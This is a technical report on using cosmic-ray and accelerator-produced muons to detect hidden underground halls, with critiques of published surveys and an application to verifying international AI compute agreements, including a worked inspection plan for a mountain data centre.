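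*The ScIDEP Muon Radiography Project at the Egyptian Pyramid of Khafre* (Gamal, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned survey that may settle the matter, with one scintillator detector in the Belzoni Chamber and another outside the pyramid. The team was still testing both detectors in March 2025.

### Could a heavy roof hide a room?

Maglich (2004), in *Probing Pyramids to Identify Internal Structure*, also objected that Alvarez's detector would have missed the King's Chamber if it had been used in Khufu's pyramid, because the extra mass in the chamber's massive granite roof almost exactly replaces the mass missing from the room. Granite is denser than limestone (2.7 against 1.8 g/cm³, by Maglich's figures).

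With those densities, hiding a room 5 m high takes 10 m of granite. The roof would also have to compensate for the room along every line of sight. A slanting muon may cross the room but miss part of the roof, or the reverse, which would leave a light or dark edge in the image. Alvarez replied to Maglich that the detector would have recorded a granite roof as a dense patch. In a reply also titled *Probing Pyramids to Identify Internal Structure*, Menchaca-Roca (2004) agreed that a roof was unlikely to compensate for a room in all directions.

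Later measurements have largely resolved the objection, because Nagoya University's muon images of Khufu's pyramid showed the King's Chamber despite its granite.

A state could still deliberately do the same. To cancel the missing mass of a hall 10 m high, 20 m wide and 30 m long in standard rock, it would need a layer of steel about 5 m thick over the whole hall, weighing about 24,000 tonnes. Even then, muons crossing at an angle could reveal the edges.

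### The TianQin tunnel

The TianQin station in Zhuhai, southern China, resembles a declared underground site more closely than a pyramid does. It is a network of tunnels about 100 m beneath a mountain, built for a project to detect gravitational waves from space. Qi and colleagues took measurements there in early 2025 and published the result in June 2026. Their detector, MuGrid-v2, had three scintillator planes, each 30 cm square, and recorded muons arriving at up to 45 degrees from the vertical.

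| Position | Dates in 2025 | Counting time |
|---|---|---|
| A | January 16–24 | 7.5 days |
| B | January 24 – February 10 | 17 days |
| C | February 10–24 | About 14 days |
| Open sky | February 25–26 | 16 hours |

The time for position C comes from the dates because Qi and colleagues list exactly the same number of seconds for C as for B, equal to 17 days, which is longer than the dates for C allow. This may be only a copying error in the published table. If the analysis also used the wrong time, the survival rate at C would be about 18% too low. Under 100 m of standard rock, an error that large would cancel the extra muons from a void about 9 m high.

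The team calculated a density map from the counts and found no unusual group of blocks, apart from air in the tunnel close to the detector. It concluded that there were no detectable anomalies above the tunnel.

### How the Metropolis–Hastings method builds a density map

Many different density maps can fit the same muon counts. A Metropolis–Hastings algorithm explores them by making random changes to one map and keeping some of the results. Qi and colleagues start from a map produced by a standard inversion method. At each step, the computer smooths a copy of the current map, then randomly changes each block's density in the current map by up to 20% of its smoothed value. It resets any negative density to zero.

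Next, the computer calculates the opacities that the new map would produce and scores the map by its likelihood:

L = exp[ −(1/2T) Σ (X_measured − X_predicted)² ]

The sum covers all lines of sight, and T sets how severely the score penalises a mismatch. If the new map scores higher than the old one, the computer keeps it. If it scores lower, the computer divides the new score by the old one, multiplies the result by 0.1, and keeps the map with that probability, so it keeps a map with half the old score 5% of the time. Accepting a few worse maps prevents the search from getting stuck on the first reasonable answer. At the end, the computer discards the early maps and averages the rest.

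In the usual version of the algorithm, the variation among the retained maps also shows how uncertain each block's density is. That would help an inspector, because a block whose density could be anything from 0 to 2.6 g/cm³ might be part of a hall. Qi and colleagues publish only the average of the maps. Their extra factor of 0.1 would also make the variation too small, since it rejects many maps that the usual version would keep. They acknowledge they had to tune the settings by hand, without clear criteria.

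### A simulated test with a very large void

Before the field survey, the team tested the algorithm in the simulation described earlier, in which five detectors counted muons for two months 50 m below 25 m cubes of air, lead and copper ore. The algorithm located the air more sharply than the standard methods did, but the test gives little indication of what the real survey could have missed.

The cube of air was an easy target. It had about two and a half times the volume of the 10 m high hall in the earlier examples, and it would nearly double the number of muons arriving directly below it, whereas the hall would add 24% under 100 m of rock. The simulation also had more counting time, with five detectors running for two months (about 300 detector-days), compared with fewer than 40 detector-days in the tunnel.

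The team measured success by precision, the proportion of blocks marked as anomalous that belonged to an anomaly. For dense material, the new algorithm raised this from 42% to 100% at one threshold. But precision does not count the blocks an algorithm fails to mark. An algorithm that marked only ten of a void's 1,000 blocks, and no others, would have a precision of 100%. To support a negative result, the team would have needed to report how often the algorithm missed a void altogether.

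### What a 5 m error could conceal

Qi and colleagues also used the muon counts to reconstruct the ground surface above the tunnel. They assumed a uniform rock density of 2.49 g/cm³, converted each opacity into a length, and compared the resulting surface with one measured by laser. The average error was 5.1 m, or 16%, which implies a typical height of only about 32 m. Much of the rock in the comparison may therefore have been well under 100 m thick.

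A large void would have produced a false dip in the reconstructed surface, so the team treated the agreement between the surfaces as further support for its negative result. But the dip is only as deep as the void is high, and a void 4 m high would produce a dip smaller than the average error of 5.1 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.4 m. The dip from a hall 10 m high would then be only 1.6 standard deviations, and errors alone would produce one at least that deep in about 6% of places.

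A hall might still stand out. The team blames most of the error on uneven rock density, which often changes gradually, whereas a hall would cause a compact dip with sharp edges. However, the team applied a median filter to the reconstructed surface to remove isolated gaps and errors near its boundary. This filter replaces each cell's height with the middle value among its neighbours, so it erases any dip that covers fewer than half of the cells it compares.

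The density map has a similar weakness. To highlight anomalies, one version leaves out every block with a density between 1.5 and 3.2 g/cm³. A block that is one-third air would not appear, because its density would be about 1.7 g/cm³. A cavity like the one workers confirmed above the Shenzhen metro tunnel, which had a reconstructed density of 1.73 to 1.76 g/cm³, would not appear either. The team also published the full map, but a reader would have to pick out such a block by its colour.

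The detector probably recorded enough muons to reveal a large hall. A detector of this size needs about 15 hours to reveal the 10 m high hall from the earlier example under 100 m of rock, and this one spent at least a week at every position. Yu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MuGrid-v2*, measured an efficiency of 86 to 91% for each layer of the prototype, so about 69% of muons would register in all three layers. If the expected count had no error, such a detector could reveal a cube of air about 7.5 m across, centred 45 m overhead, at five sigma in 14 days. Qi and colleagues give no such detection limit, so readers cannot tell whether "no anomalies" excludes a hall, a tunnel or neither.

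### What a sound negative must report

A report of a negative result should start with a coverage map showing how many detector positions had a view of each part of the rock and how many muons crossed it. Describing the searched region as "above the tunnel" is too vague. Each TianQin position had a view out to 45 degrees from vertical, so at a height of 10 m it covered a circle only 20 m across, and there could be gaps between the circles. Alvarez's figure of 19% is much more useful, because readers can work out from it that about four-fifths of the pyramid remained unexamined.

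Inside the covered region, the team should state the smallest void it could have detected in each direction. *The use of cosmic muons in detecting heterogeneities in large volumes* (2007) found that this minimum size depends on how much material lies along the muon's path. An approximate formula follows from Alvarez's 1/X² rule and the effect of errors in the expected count:

h = (kX/2) × √(1/N + s²)

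Here h is the height of the void, X the thickness of rock, N the number of muons in the patch, s the fractional error in the expected count, and k the number of sigma required. The table applies the formula to Alvarez's survey, with X = 100 m, k = 5 and the additional error of about 1% estimated above.

| Width of void, if 40 m above the detector | Muons from its direction | Height for a five-sigma excess on average | Height for a 95% chance of reaching five sigma |
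|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1,600 | 6.9 m | 9.1 m |
| 4 m | 6,400 | 4.2 m | 5.6 m |
| 6 m | 14,400 | 3.5 m | 4.7 m |

The last column is there because a threshold alone does not give the chance of missing a void. If a team reports only the size of void that produces an excess of five sigma on average, it is describing a void that its survey would miss about half the time, because chance would push the measured excess below five. To exceed the threshold 95% of the time, a void has to produce about 6.6 sigma on average, which makes it about a third taller.

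The formula is only as accurate as the value of s, and a team can easily underestimate its own errors. A blind test checks the whole analysis. Someone outside the analysis team adds simulated voids to copies of the real data and keeps their positions and sizes secret. For a void that should raise the count by 10%, this person adds a random number of muon tracks, averaging 10% of the expected count, in the directions that pass through the void. Some copies should contain no added void, so that the test also measures false alarms. The analysts then process every copy in the same way, including any filters and corrections.

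Alvarez's imitation chamber was close to such a test, but the physicists knew where they had put it. Bross and colleagues' simulated pyramid had voids from 1 to 6 m across, which would be a good range of sizes to test. Inspectors would need many trials for each size and depth that mattered. Even if the analysts found every added void, they would need 59 trials to show with 95% confidence that the chance of missing one was below 5%.

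## Artificial muon beams and the limit set by the natural flux

A search under thick rock can take months because few natural muons get through, and nobody can increase the natural flux. An accelerator can make muons on demand and send them in a chosen direction, including sideways or down. Muon production has been limited to large research sites such as Fermilab and CERN, according to Seed Daily. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is funding work on smaller sources that would produce muons with energies from tens to hundreds of GeV. Several groups have now made muons with lasers, though at much lower energies.

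### How a laser makes muons

A short, intense laser pulse turns gas into plasma, a mixture of free electrons and ions. The pulse pushes the light electrons aside as it passes, while the heavier ions barely move. The separated charges form a wave, called a wakefield, behind the pulse. Its electric field accelerates some of the electrons. The field can give an electron almost 100 GeV per metre, about 1,000 times as much as a conventional accelerator, according to *Single-Shot High-Energy Muon and Particle Radiography* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

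The electrons then hit a block of heavy metal. When a nucleus deflects a fast electron, the electron emits a photon. A photon with more than about 0.21 GeV can turn into two muons of opposite charge near another nucleus, but it is about 40,000 times more likely to turn into an electron and a positron. Photons also knock neutrons and pions out of nuclei, and the pions can decay into more muons. The experimenters have to separate the muons from the other particles.

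### The image made at ELI-NP

ELI-NP, a laser centre near Bucharest, has one of the world's most powerful lasers. In September 2026 a team there reported an image made mostly with laser-produced muons (Dobre, Ghenuche and colleagues, *Imaging with GeV muons produced via laser-wakefield-accelerated electrons*). The laser can deliver 230 joules in 23 millionths of a billionth of a second, at most once a minute. It accelerated electrons to about 8 GeV in a gas target 6 cm long, and the electrons then hit a lead block 40 cm thick.

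Behind the block were plastic and paraffin to slow the neutrons, then a concrete wall 2 m thick. The team put a one-square-metre scintillator detector, designed for natural muons, in a van outside the building. A stack of lead bricks up to 25 cm wide stood about 30 cm in front of the detector, 23 m from the source. The muons crossed the concrete before they reached the lead.

The image combined 30 shots, which take about half an hour at the laser's maximum rate. The signal was 26% weaker in a strip 22.5 to 25 cm wide, which matches the width of the lead. In simulations, muons needed at least 1.5 GeV at the source to reach the detector, and the most energetic had 6 to 7 GeV.

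The detector could not identify individual particles, so the team relied on the beam's shape and on simulation. When they moved the van sideways at a distance of 20 m, the signal peaked on the beam's axis and was 4.5 m wide at half its peak. The simulation predicted 4.4 m. It also predicted that neutrons and gamma rays would outnumber the muons, but that they would be spread almost evenly and each would leave little energy in the scintillator. Muons supplied 87% of the simulated signal, and a simulation without them did not reproduce the lead's shadow.

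A timing measurement, however, adds little support for the claim that the particles were muons. They took an average of 12.4 billionths of a second to travel 3.1 m between two detector layers, whereas muons at nearly the speed of light would take 10.3. The individual times varied by about 1.3 billionths of a second, so the discrepancy could be a timing error.

Zhu and colleagues had more direct evidence of muons but a less convincing muon image. At Colorado State University in 2024, they recorded 392 possible muon decays over 4,955 laser shots. The delays before decay gave an average lifetime of 2.3 ± 0.3 millionths of a second, which agrees with the known value of 2.2. A detector in a truck parked outside the building also recorded the shadow of 60 cm of lead and 15 cm of plastic. A single shot was enough to show the shadow, but muons accounted for only about 20% of it, and neutrons and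 pions for most of the rest.

### Present lasers compared with the sky

Zhu and colleagues estimate that their source produced 5,000 to 6,500 muons per shot on average, and up to 47,000 in the best shots. At their conversion rates, the 600 million electrons of about 8 GeV in one of the Romanian simulations for ELI-NP would produce roughly 6,000 muons.

If the 6,000 to 47,000 muons from one shot spread out as widely as the Romanian beam did, about 260 to 2,000 would cross each square metre at the beam's centre, 20 m from the source. Cosmic rays supply about 10,000 muons per square metre every minute, or about 1,000 from near the horizon. At one shot a minute, such a laser source would therefore provide fewer muons than arrive from overhead, and roughly as many as arrive from near the horizon.

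Zhu and colleagues calculate a much higher figure for their best shots, 50 muons per square centimetre at the lead object. That many natural muons take more than eight hours to arrive from near the horizon. The figure is hard to reconcile with a total of 47,000 muons, because at that density all of them would land within a circle 35 cm across, some 15 m from the source.

Muons from a laser source do arrive together, at a known time and from a known direction, so a detector that records only during the pulse excludes almost all natural muons. But the detector cannot separate the muons' tracks if many hit the same part of it at once. The ELI-NP team measured the total signal in each scintillator bar instead of counting muons.

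Lasers must fire more often before they can save much time. In the earlier example of a hall under 100 m of rock, a one-square-metre detector directly below needed about 430 muons from the hall's directions, which cosmic rays supplied in 1.3 hours. If an artificial beam had a similar mix of energies and each shot sent one muon through the rock to the detector, collecting that many would take about seven hours at one shot a minute, but less than half a second at 1,000 shots a second. A faster firing rate would not remove errors in the assumed density of the rock.

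### Berkeley Lab's transportable source

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California wants to build a muon source that a mining company could take to an ore deposit. Its laser accelerator has already produced muons, and *Measurement of directional muon beams generated at the Berkeley Lab Laser Accelerator* (2024) predicts that such sources could cut exposure times by orders of magnitude. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research, funds the current three-year project. Berkeley Lab is working with Ideon Technologies, which already surveys mines with natural muons.

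The project's immediate goal is a more powerful accelerator. Physicists at Berkeley have accelerated electrons to 10 GeV in a single stage 30 cm long. They now plan to join two stages of about 6 GeV each to reach more than 12 GeV. Between the stages, a plasma lens will refocus the electrons, and a plasma mirror will direct a laser pulse into the second stage. If this works, they could in principle add more stages to reach 30 and eventually 100 GeV.

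The work is limited to laboratory research for now, with no field tests, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determination Form* (2026), an environmental review signed in June. The same form covers a KoBold Metals project that combines underground muon detectors with seismic sensors and does include field tests.

Berkeley's announcement calls the future source compact and portable but gives no dimensions. Science News' *Lasers made muon beams, no massive accelerator needed* describes portable muon scanners as a future possibility. The accelerator stage is only a small part of the equipment. At ELI-NP the lead block alone weighed about 900 kg, and the plastic and paraffin behind it were 1.6 m thick. Berkeley Lab used 40.5 cm of lead and 1 m of steel, encased in a concrete block, to stop the other particles in its muon experiment.

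An earlier four-year Berkeley project, funded by DARPA, was more explicitly about security. Berkeley Lab's *Unlocking the potential of muon imaging* lists mines and bunkers among the possible targets. The physicists planned to reach 10 GeV, then 20 GeV, and to show how a transportable source could reach 100 GeV. They said a usable source would need thousands of pulses a second, far more than current lasers can deliver, and were designing systems that combine many fibre lasers.

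Ideon is also part of a separate experiment at ELI-NP, according to The Quantum Insider's *Ideon Technologies Joins Consortium for Laser-Driven Muon Imaging*. The group planned five weeks of imaging from August 2026 using 8 to 15 GeV electrons, and its simulations predicted tens of thousands of muons per shot. The same announcement puts the ARPA-E project's goal at 20 to 25 GeV, about twice Berkeley's own figure.

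### Muons from fixed accelerators

Conventional accelerators are large, but they can fire much more often than present lasers, and their pulses vary less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation study of accelerator-based muography using the GeV-scale forward muon component*, simulated muon imaging at SHINE, an X-ray facility under construction in Shanghai. During testing, the machine would send 50 pulses of 3 GeV electrons into a copper target each second. A concrete wall 3 m thick would stop most charged particles other than muons.

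About 51 muons a second would reach a detector 50 cm square behind the wall, and about 14 a second would give usable tracks. The natural flux through a horizontal detector of the same size is only slightly lower than 51 a second. In the simulation, scattering tomography with these muons produced a satisfactory image of 2 cm lead cubes in about six hours. With 8 GeV electrons and 50,000 pulses a second, more than 50,000 muons a second might reach the detector, and the same image could take as little as six seconds.

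These muons would suit objects small enough to bring to Shanghai. In the 3 GeV simulation, they have at most 1.2 GeV left after the wall, enough to cross only 2 or 3 m of rock. According to Berkeley Lab, a conventional accelerator would have to be kilometres long to give electrons 100 GeV.

Muon colliders, proposed for particle research, would have more than enough energy. *The muon collider* (Dudko, 2026) includes muography among their possible side uses. One design would collide muons of 5,000 GeV each, and even a 1,000 GeV muon can cross more than 900 m of rock. But that design needs about 70 km of tunnels, and nobody has yet demonstrated its main technologies at the required performance. Its beam would be useful to an inspector only if the suspect mountain were nearby.

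### How much rock a beam could cross

A muon loses slightly more than half a GeV per metre of rock, so it needs about 60 GeV to cross 100 m. The table gives the greatest distance a muon could travel if it carried all the energy of the electron that produced it.

| Source | Electron energy | Greatest distance in standard rock |
|---|---|---|
| ELI-NP, 2026 image | About 8 GeV | 15 m |
| Colorado State University, 2024 | Up to 10 GeV | 19 m |
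| Berkeley Lab, current goal | 12 GeV | 22 m |
| ELI-NP, experiment planned for August 2026 | Up to 15 GeV | 27 m |
| Berkeley Lab, later stages | 30 GeV | 51 m |
| Berkeley Lab, long-term goal | 100 GeV | 154 m |

Real muons would not get this far, because the electron gives the photon only part of its energy and the two muons share what the photon has. The 8 GeV electrons at ELI-NP produced muons of at most 6 to 7 GeV, which could cross about 13 m of rock. A source would therefore need electrons of well over 60 GeV to send a useful number of muons through 100 m, at least six times the energy that laser accelerators have reached in these experiments. The Department of Energy's form lists a range of 50 to 200 m, but crossing 200 m requires muons of about 134 GeV, above even Berkeley's 100 GeV goal.

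The muons can also have too much energy: if they could all cross the solid rock, a hall would not change the count. The operator needs either many muons that can get through only if a hall shortens their path through rock, or a detector that measures each muon's remaining energy. A source with adjustable energy would help, because the operator could match the energy to the distance.

### A detector beyond the suspected hall

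To use a muon beam, inspectors would have to place the source on one side of the suspected hall and a detector on the other, because a void does not reflect muons back to the source the way an object reflects radar waves.

Suppose inspectors in a declared hall suspect another hall beneath the floor. They could aim a muon beam downwards, but they would need a detector in a tunnel or borehole below the suspected hall. That detector could also use natural muons, but the beam would cross less rock because it would start below the overburden. If there were 100 m of rock above the declared hall and the detector were 50 m below its floor, natural muons would cross 150 m of rock and the beam only 50 m. A hall 10 m high would remove 20% of the rock on the beam's path but only about 7% on the natural muons' path, so errors in the assumed density would be much less likely to hide the hall in a beam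 measurement.

A beam would help most between two tunnels at the same level, because very few natural muons arrive near the horizontal. If the tunnels were 50 m apart, the beam would need muons of about 29 GeV. Inspectors could test the rock between the tunnels by moving the source along one and the detector along the other, but they would learn nothing about a hall beyond either tunnel.

If the site had only one tunnel, the detector would have to go outside the mountain or into a borehole on the far side of the suspected hall. A muon would need about 220 GeV to get from a tunnel 300 m inside the mountain to a detector outside. A borehole could be much closer, and a strong beam would partly make up for the small area of a detector that fits inside one. But the inspectors would need permission to drill past the suspected hall, and they could instead drill straight towards it.

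## What an AI agreement would ask inspectors to establish underground

An empty hall inside a mountain matters to inspectors, even though it would break no limit on AI, because it could hold enough computer chips to train a powerful model in secret. The smallest hall they need to find therefore depends on how many chips a state could misuse.

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits AI training or sends inspectors into data centres. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

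### Hidden sites and hidden rooms

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. An agreement could cap the computing used in a training run, and inspectors could check how declared data centres use their chips. Those checks would be worth little if a state had another large set of chips at an undeclared site.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out two separate goals for inspectors. They would have to establish that no unknown data centre exists and that known data centres contain no undeclared chips. A state that planned to cheat would choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so strict checks on declared chips do not make up for weak checks on hidden ones.

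A hidden room at a declared site may be harder to notice from outside than a separate hidden site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draw about 6 MW and 100,000 draw about 130 MW. A declared site with 100,000 of these chips could add 5,000 in a secret hall and use only about 5% more power. The hall could also share the site's power lines, cooling pipes and roads, so an analyst looking at satellite images would see nothing unusual.

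Proving that a hall doesn't exist is also harder than proving that it does, because a state can take inspectors into a hall but can't take them to every place where one might be. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this uneven burden of proof among the challenges of verification.

### What the proposals offer against undeclared data centres

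Scher and Thiergart, who wrote their paper at the US non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could register chips as they leave the factory, count them at declared data centres and watch them with cameras. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter 2026 version, gives the same advice.

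They think a state that had a group of 5,000 chips could probably hide it. A search for secret data centres might work if the agreement had to cover only sites with more than 50,000 chips, but a state could get around that threshold by splitting its training run across smaller sites. In their example, 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, a determined state could afford it. Harack and colleagues also assume that verification will have to cover small data centres.

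A state would have no chips to put in an undeclared hall if chip tracking worked perfectly, but millions of chips are already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, reports that the research group Epoch AI has used public sources to identify facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch has not identified where the other 17 million or so are, and 5,000 chips would be only 0.03% of those. Intelligence agencies presumably know where many of these are.

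The same review argues that if inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, they would need to search for hidden sites only when the agreement began. That timing makes muon imaging harder, because inspectors would have no earlier survey of the same rock for comparison.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) assesses ten methods. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their own location or any unauthorised use.

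Wasil and colleagues recognise that a state could build a data centre underground to hide it from satellites and pump the waste heat into a large body of water. To counter this, they propose intelligence work, energy monitoring and chip tracking. None of the ten methods they survey can detect a void in rock, and they do not mention muons.

MIRI's summary mentions neither muons nor underground halls, but an appendix to the full paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warns that some detection methods may not, on their own, distinguish data centres from other underground construction. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of underground data centres in a footnote, but argue that building underground would cost more and involve more people who might reveal it.

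Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a facility with its declared design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. This is the closest practice to a muon survey in Baker and colleagues' paper. At an underground site, it would work best during excavation. If the builders finished before the agreement began, they could have sealed the entrance to a hall behind concrete, and inspectors would need some way to examine the rock behind the walls.

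### How large a hall the chips need

Muon imaging detects missing rock, so inspectors have to convert a number of chips into a floor area and a ceiling height. In a common arrangement, each server holds eight H100s, and each rack holds four servers and draws about 40 kW. The table uses 3 m² of floor per rack, including its share of the aisles, and a ceiling height of 5 m, which leaves room for cables, pipes and air above racks just over 2 m tall. These are round figures, and a builder trying to hide the room could make it smaller.

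| H100 chips | Power | Racks | Floor area | Length of a hall 20 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 157 | 470 m² | 24 m |
| 50,000 | 65 MW | 1,563 | 4,700 m² | 235 m |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3,125 | 9,400 m² | 470 m |

At the 5,000-chip threshold, inspectors would look for a hall about 20 m wide, 25 m long and 5 m high. Transformers and cooling equipment take up more space, but a state could put them in the declared part of the site.

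The 20 m by 30 m hall in the earlier examples has enough floor for about 6,400 chips but is twice as high as it needs to be. Halving its height would cut the excess of muons from 24% to about 11% under 100 m of standard rock, and from 10% to about 5% under 300 m. The same detector would then need to count for four to five times as long. Under 300 m, a five-sigma detection would also require the expected count to be accurate to better than 1%.

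A single hall for 100,000 chips would be much easier to find. Digging it would produce about 125,000 tonnes of rock, compared with 6,600 tonnes for the smaller hall. But a state could divide the chips among several halls, or put 5,000 of them in a tunnel 5 m wide and 100 m long.

The space needed is also shrinking. Nvidia's later liquid-cooled racks hold 72 chips each, so 5,000 of them would fit in about 210 m², and each chip is faster than an H100. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a task that takes 5,000 H100s now would take about 560 in two years, which would fit in about 55 m². An agreement would have to lower its threshold regularly, and muon surveys would become less useful each time.

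A muon image would hardly distinguish a hall full of server racks from an empty one, because a one-tonne rack, spread over its 3 m² of floor, adds only as much mass as 13 cm of rock. Inspectors who found an undeclared hall would still have to enter it, or drill into it and insert a camera, to find out whether the state had broken the agreement.

### Casks and warheads

Physicists have proposed several uses of muons in arms control, mostly for examining dense objects in known positions. One is to check casks of spent nuclear fuel, which contains plutonium. Inspectors put seals on the lids, but if a seal fails, they may have to return the cask to a cooling pool to open it, which is expensive and often impractical.

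*Cosmic Ray Muon Radiography Applications in Safeguards and Arms Control* (2018) describes a test at Idaho National Laboratory on a cask that had 24 slots and held 18 fuel assemblies. The test used scattering tomography, which measures how much the cask's contents deflect each muon. Two detectors, each 1.2 m square, recorded muons on opposite sides of the cask over nine weeks.

The columns with several missing assemblies differed from a simulated full cask by more than five sigma. A column with one missing assembly differed by 2.3 sigma, but a column with none missing also differed by about two sigma. The test could therefore detect several missing assemblies, but could not reliably detect just one. Wind also shook the detectors and spoiled the data from one side of the cask.

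Bartman (2025), in *The mighty muon*, reports that Los Alamos physicists planned to return to Idaho that summer with much larger detectors and image casks from several sides. Poulson, Durham and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Spent Fuel Containers Before Deep Geological Storage with Cosmic Ray Muons*, simulated a similar check on sealed casks just before burial, inspectors' last chance to examine them.

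Warheads pose a different problem, because inspectors have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design, and scattering tomography could reveal too much. The 2018 paper describes an alternative that uses negative muons. Some of these stop in uranium or plutonium, where a nucleus captures the muon and may then emit neutrons. A tracker above the object records each muon's path, and nearby neutron detectors show which muons led to neutron emission.

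In a 24-hour test at Los Alamos, three 20 kg cubes of uranium under 2.5 cm of steel appeared as three separate sources. Inspectors might use such a system above a closed missile hatch on a submarine to count the warheads inside. Physicists would first have to test it on larger amounts of material and find out how much of the warheads' design it reveals.

For both casks and warheads, inspectors know where to put the detectors, and the target is denser than its surroundings. But a hidden hall is a gap in the rock at an unknown position. The closest work in nuclear safeguards is the waste-repository study by Gadey and colleagues, which did not include a search for a void. The US government's nuclear non-proliferation research office supported that study.

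### What nuclear inspectors learned about undeclared sites

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that early IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, a weakness that Baker and colleagues want to avoid in an AI agreement. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen nuclear safeguards considerably.

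Many states have since accepted agreements called Additional Protocols. These states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear sites, and inspectors face much less political difficulty in visiting a suspect site. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. Inspectors still depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

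A similar right in an AI agreement would let inspectors visit the tunnels and buildings around a declared hall. For a muon survey, they would also need permission to leave detectors there for weeks, in positions they chose, and to protect the detectors from tampering.

There are precedents for staying that long. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The IAEA also keeps cameras running continuously at declared nuclear facilities. A muon detector could stay at a site on similar terms, although the inspectors at Votkinsk watched a gate and did not need to examine the ground around the factory.

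Inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would be closer to an underground search. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors could search up to 1,000 km² for evidence of a nuclear explosion. The treaty allows an inspection to last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more, which would be long enough for many muon surveys. But the treaty has never entered into force, and an inspection would begin only after a member state requested one.

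That condition could be a serious obstacle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states have tended not to demand formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. An agreement could avoid this by routinely allowing muon detectors at every declared underground site, so that no government had to make an accusation. A state might still refuse, because the detectors would also map any military tunnels overhead that were unrelated to AI.

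## A worked inspection of a declared site inside a mountain

In this fictional example, a state has declared an AI computing centre inside a mountain. Its halls and tunnels are all on one level, under 150 m of standard rock, and the ground above is flat. An agreement requires inspectors to show that an area of 500 by 500 m contains no undeclared hall large enough for 5,000 H100 chips. Such a hall would be about 20 m wide, 25 m long and 5 m high.

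The closest real case is the nuclear waste repository, where inspectors have to check that the site matches its declared design and an unknown tunnel nearby would be a safeguards problem. Weekes, Aymanns and colleagues, in *Design Information Verification Of A Geological Repository For High Level Waste*, added detectors and extra voids to a computer model of a repository to find the smallest void that muons could reveal in a practical time. Thompson, Aymanns and colleagues (2021), in *The use of muon tomography in safeguarding nuclear geological repositories*, compared simulated spheres and cylinders. Neither a void's volume nor its apparent size from the detector was enough to predict whether the detector would find it. The void's angle from the vertical also mattered, so the worked example treats halls above, beside and below the declared level separately.

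### Halls above the declared level

To look for halls overhead, inspectors can place the detectors in the declared rooms. Suppose each one records muons arriving at up to 45 degrees from the vertical, like the detectors that Qi and colleagues simulated. At 50 m above the detector, its view is a circle with a radius of 50 m. To cover 250,000 m² at that height without gaps, the circles have to overlap, with the detectors 87 m apart in a honeycomb pattern. This takes about 39 positions, plus a few more along the edges.

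The flux curve from the earlier examples gives 1.5 muons per cm² per steradian per day through 150 m of standard rock. A hall 5 m high removes 3.3% of that rock and raises the muon count from its direction by about 8%. If the hall's floor is 50 m directly above a one-square-metre detector, about 2,300 muons a day would arrive from that direction if the rock were solid. The 8% excess would reach five sigma in 1.7 days.

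The hardest place to search is where three circles meet, because a hall there is 45 degrees from the vertical for all three detectors. The muon flux from that direction is about half the overhead flux, and the hall looks less than half as large as it would from directly below. If each detector has two panels 1 m square and 50 cm apart, only about half of the muons arriving at that angle cross both panels. The inspectors can partly compensate by adding the three counts.

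Suppose the detectors record 85% of the muons and the inspectors know the expected count to within 1%. After four weeks, a hall at the meeting point would produce an average excess of 6.4 sigma, with about a 90% chance of passing the five-sigma threshold. If the uncertainty were 1.5%, the average excess would drop to 4.9 sigma and the inspectors would miss the hall about half the time. Even with unlimited counting time, the average excess would then reach only 5.7 sigma. The inspectors should therefore put as much effort into reducing the uncertainty in the expected count as into counting muons.

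At four weeks each, 39 positions take 156 detector-weeks. Ten detectors could finish in four rounds, or 16 weeks, and twenty could finish in 8 weeks. Detectors 30 cm square have about an eleventh of the area and would need most of a year at each position.

The spacing depends on the lowest hall that the inspectors want to find, because a detector's view is narrower closer to it:

| Lowest hall to find (height of floor above detectors) | Distance between detectors | Positions | Time at each position | Total with ten detectors |
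|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 173 m | 10 | 16 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 50 m | 87 m | 39 | 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 20 m | 35 m | 240 | 5 days | 17 weeks |

The totals are nearly equal because a closer hall appears larger from each detector but is in view of fewer detectors. A layout for low halls also finds higher ones, but the 39-position layout covers only about a fifth of the area at a height of 20 m. The inspectors would therefore do best to move the detectors often. The totals exclude moving time, which would add several weeks to a survey with 240 positions.

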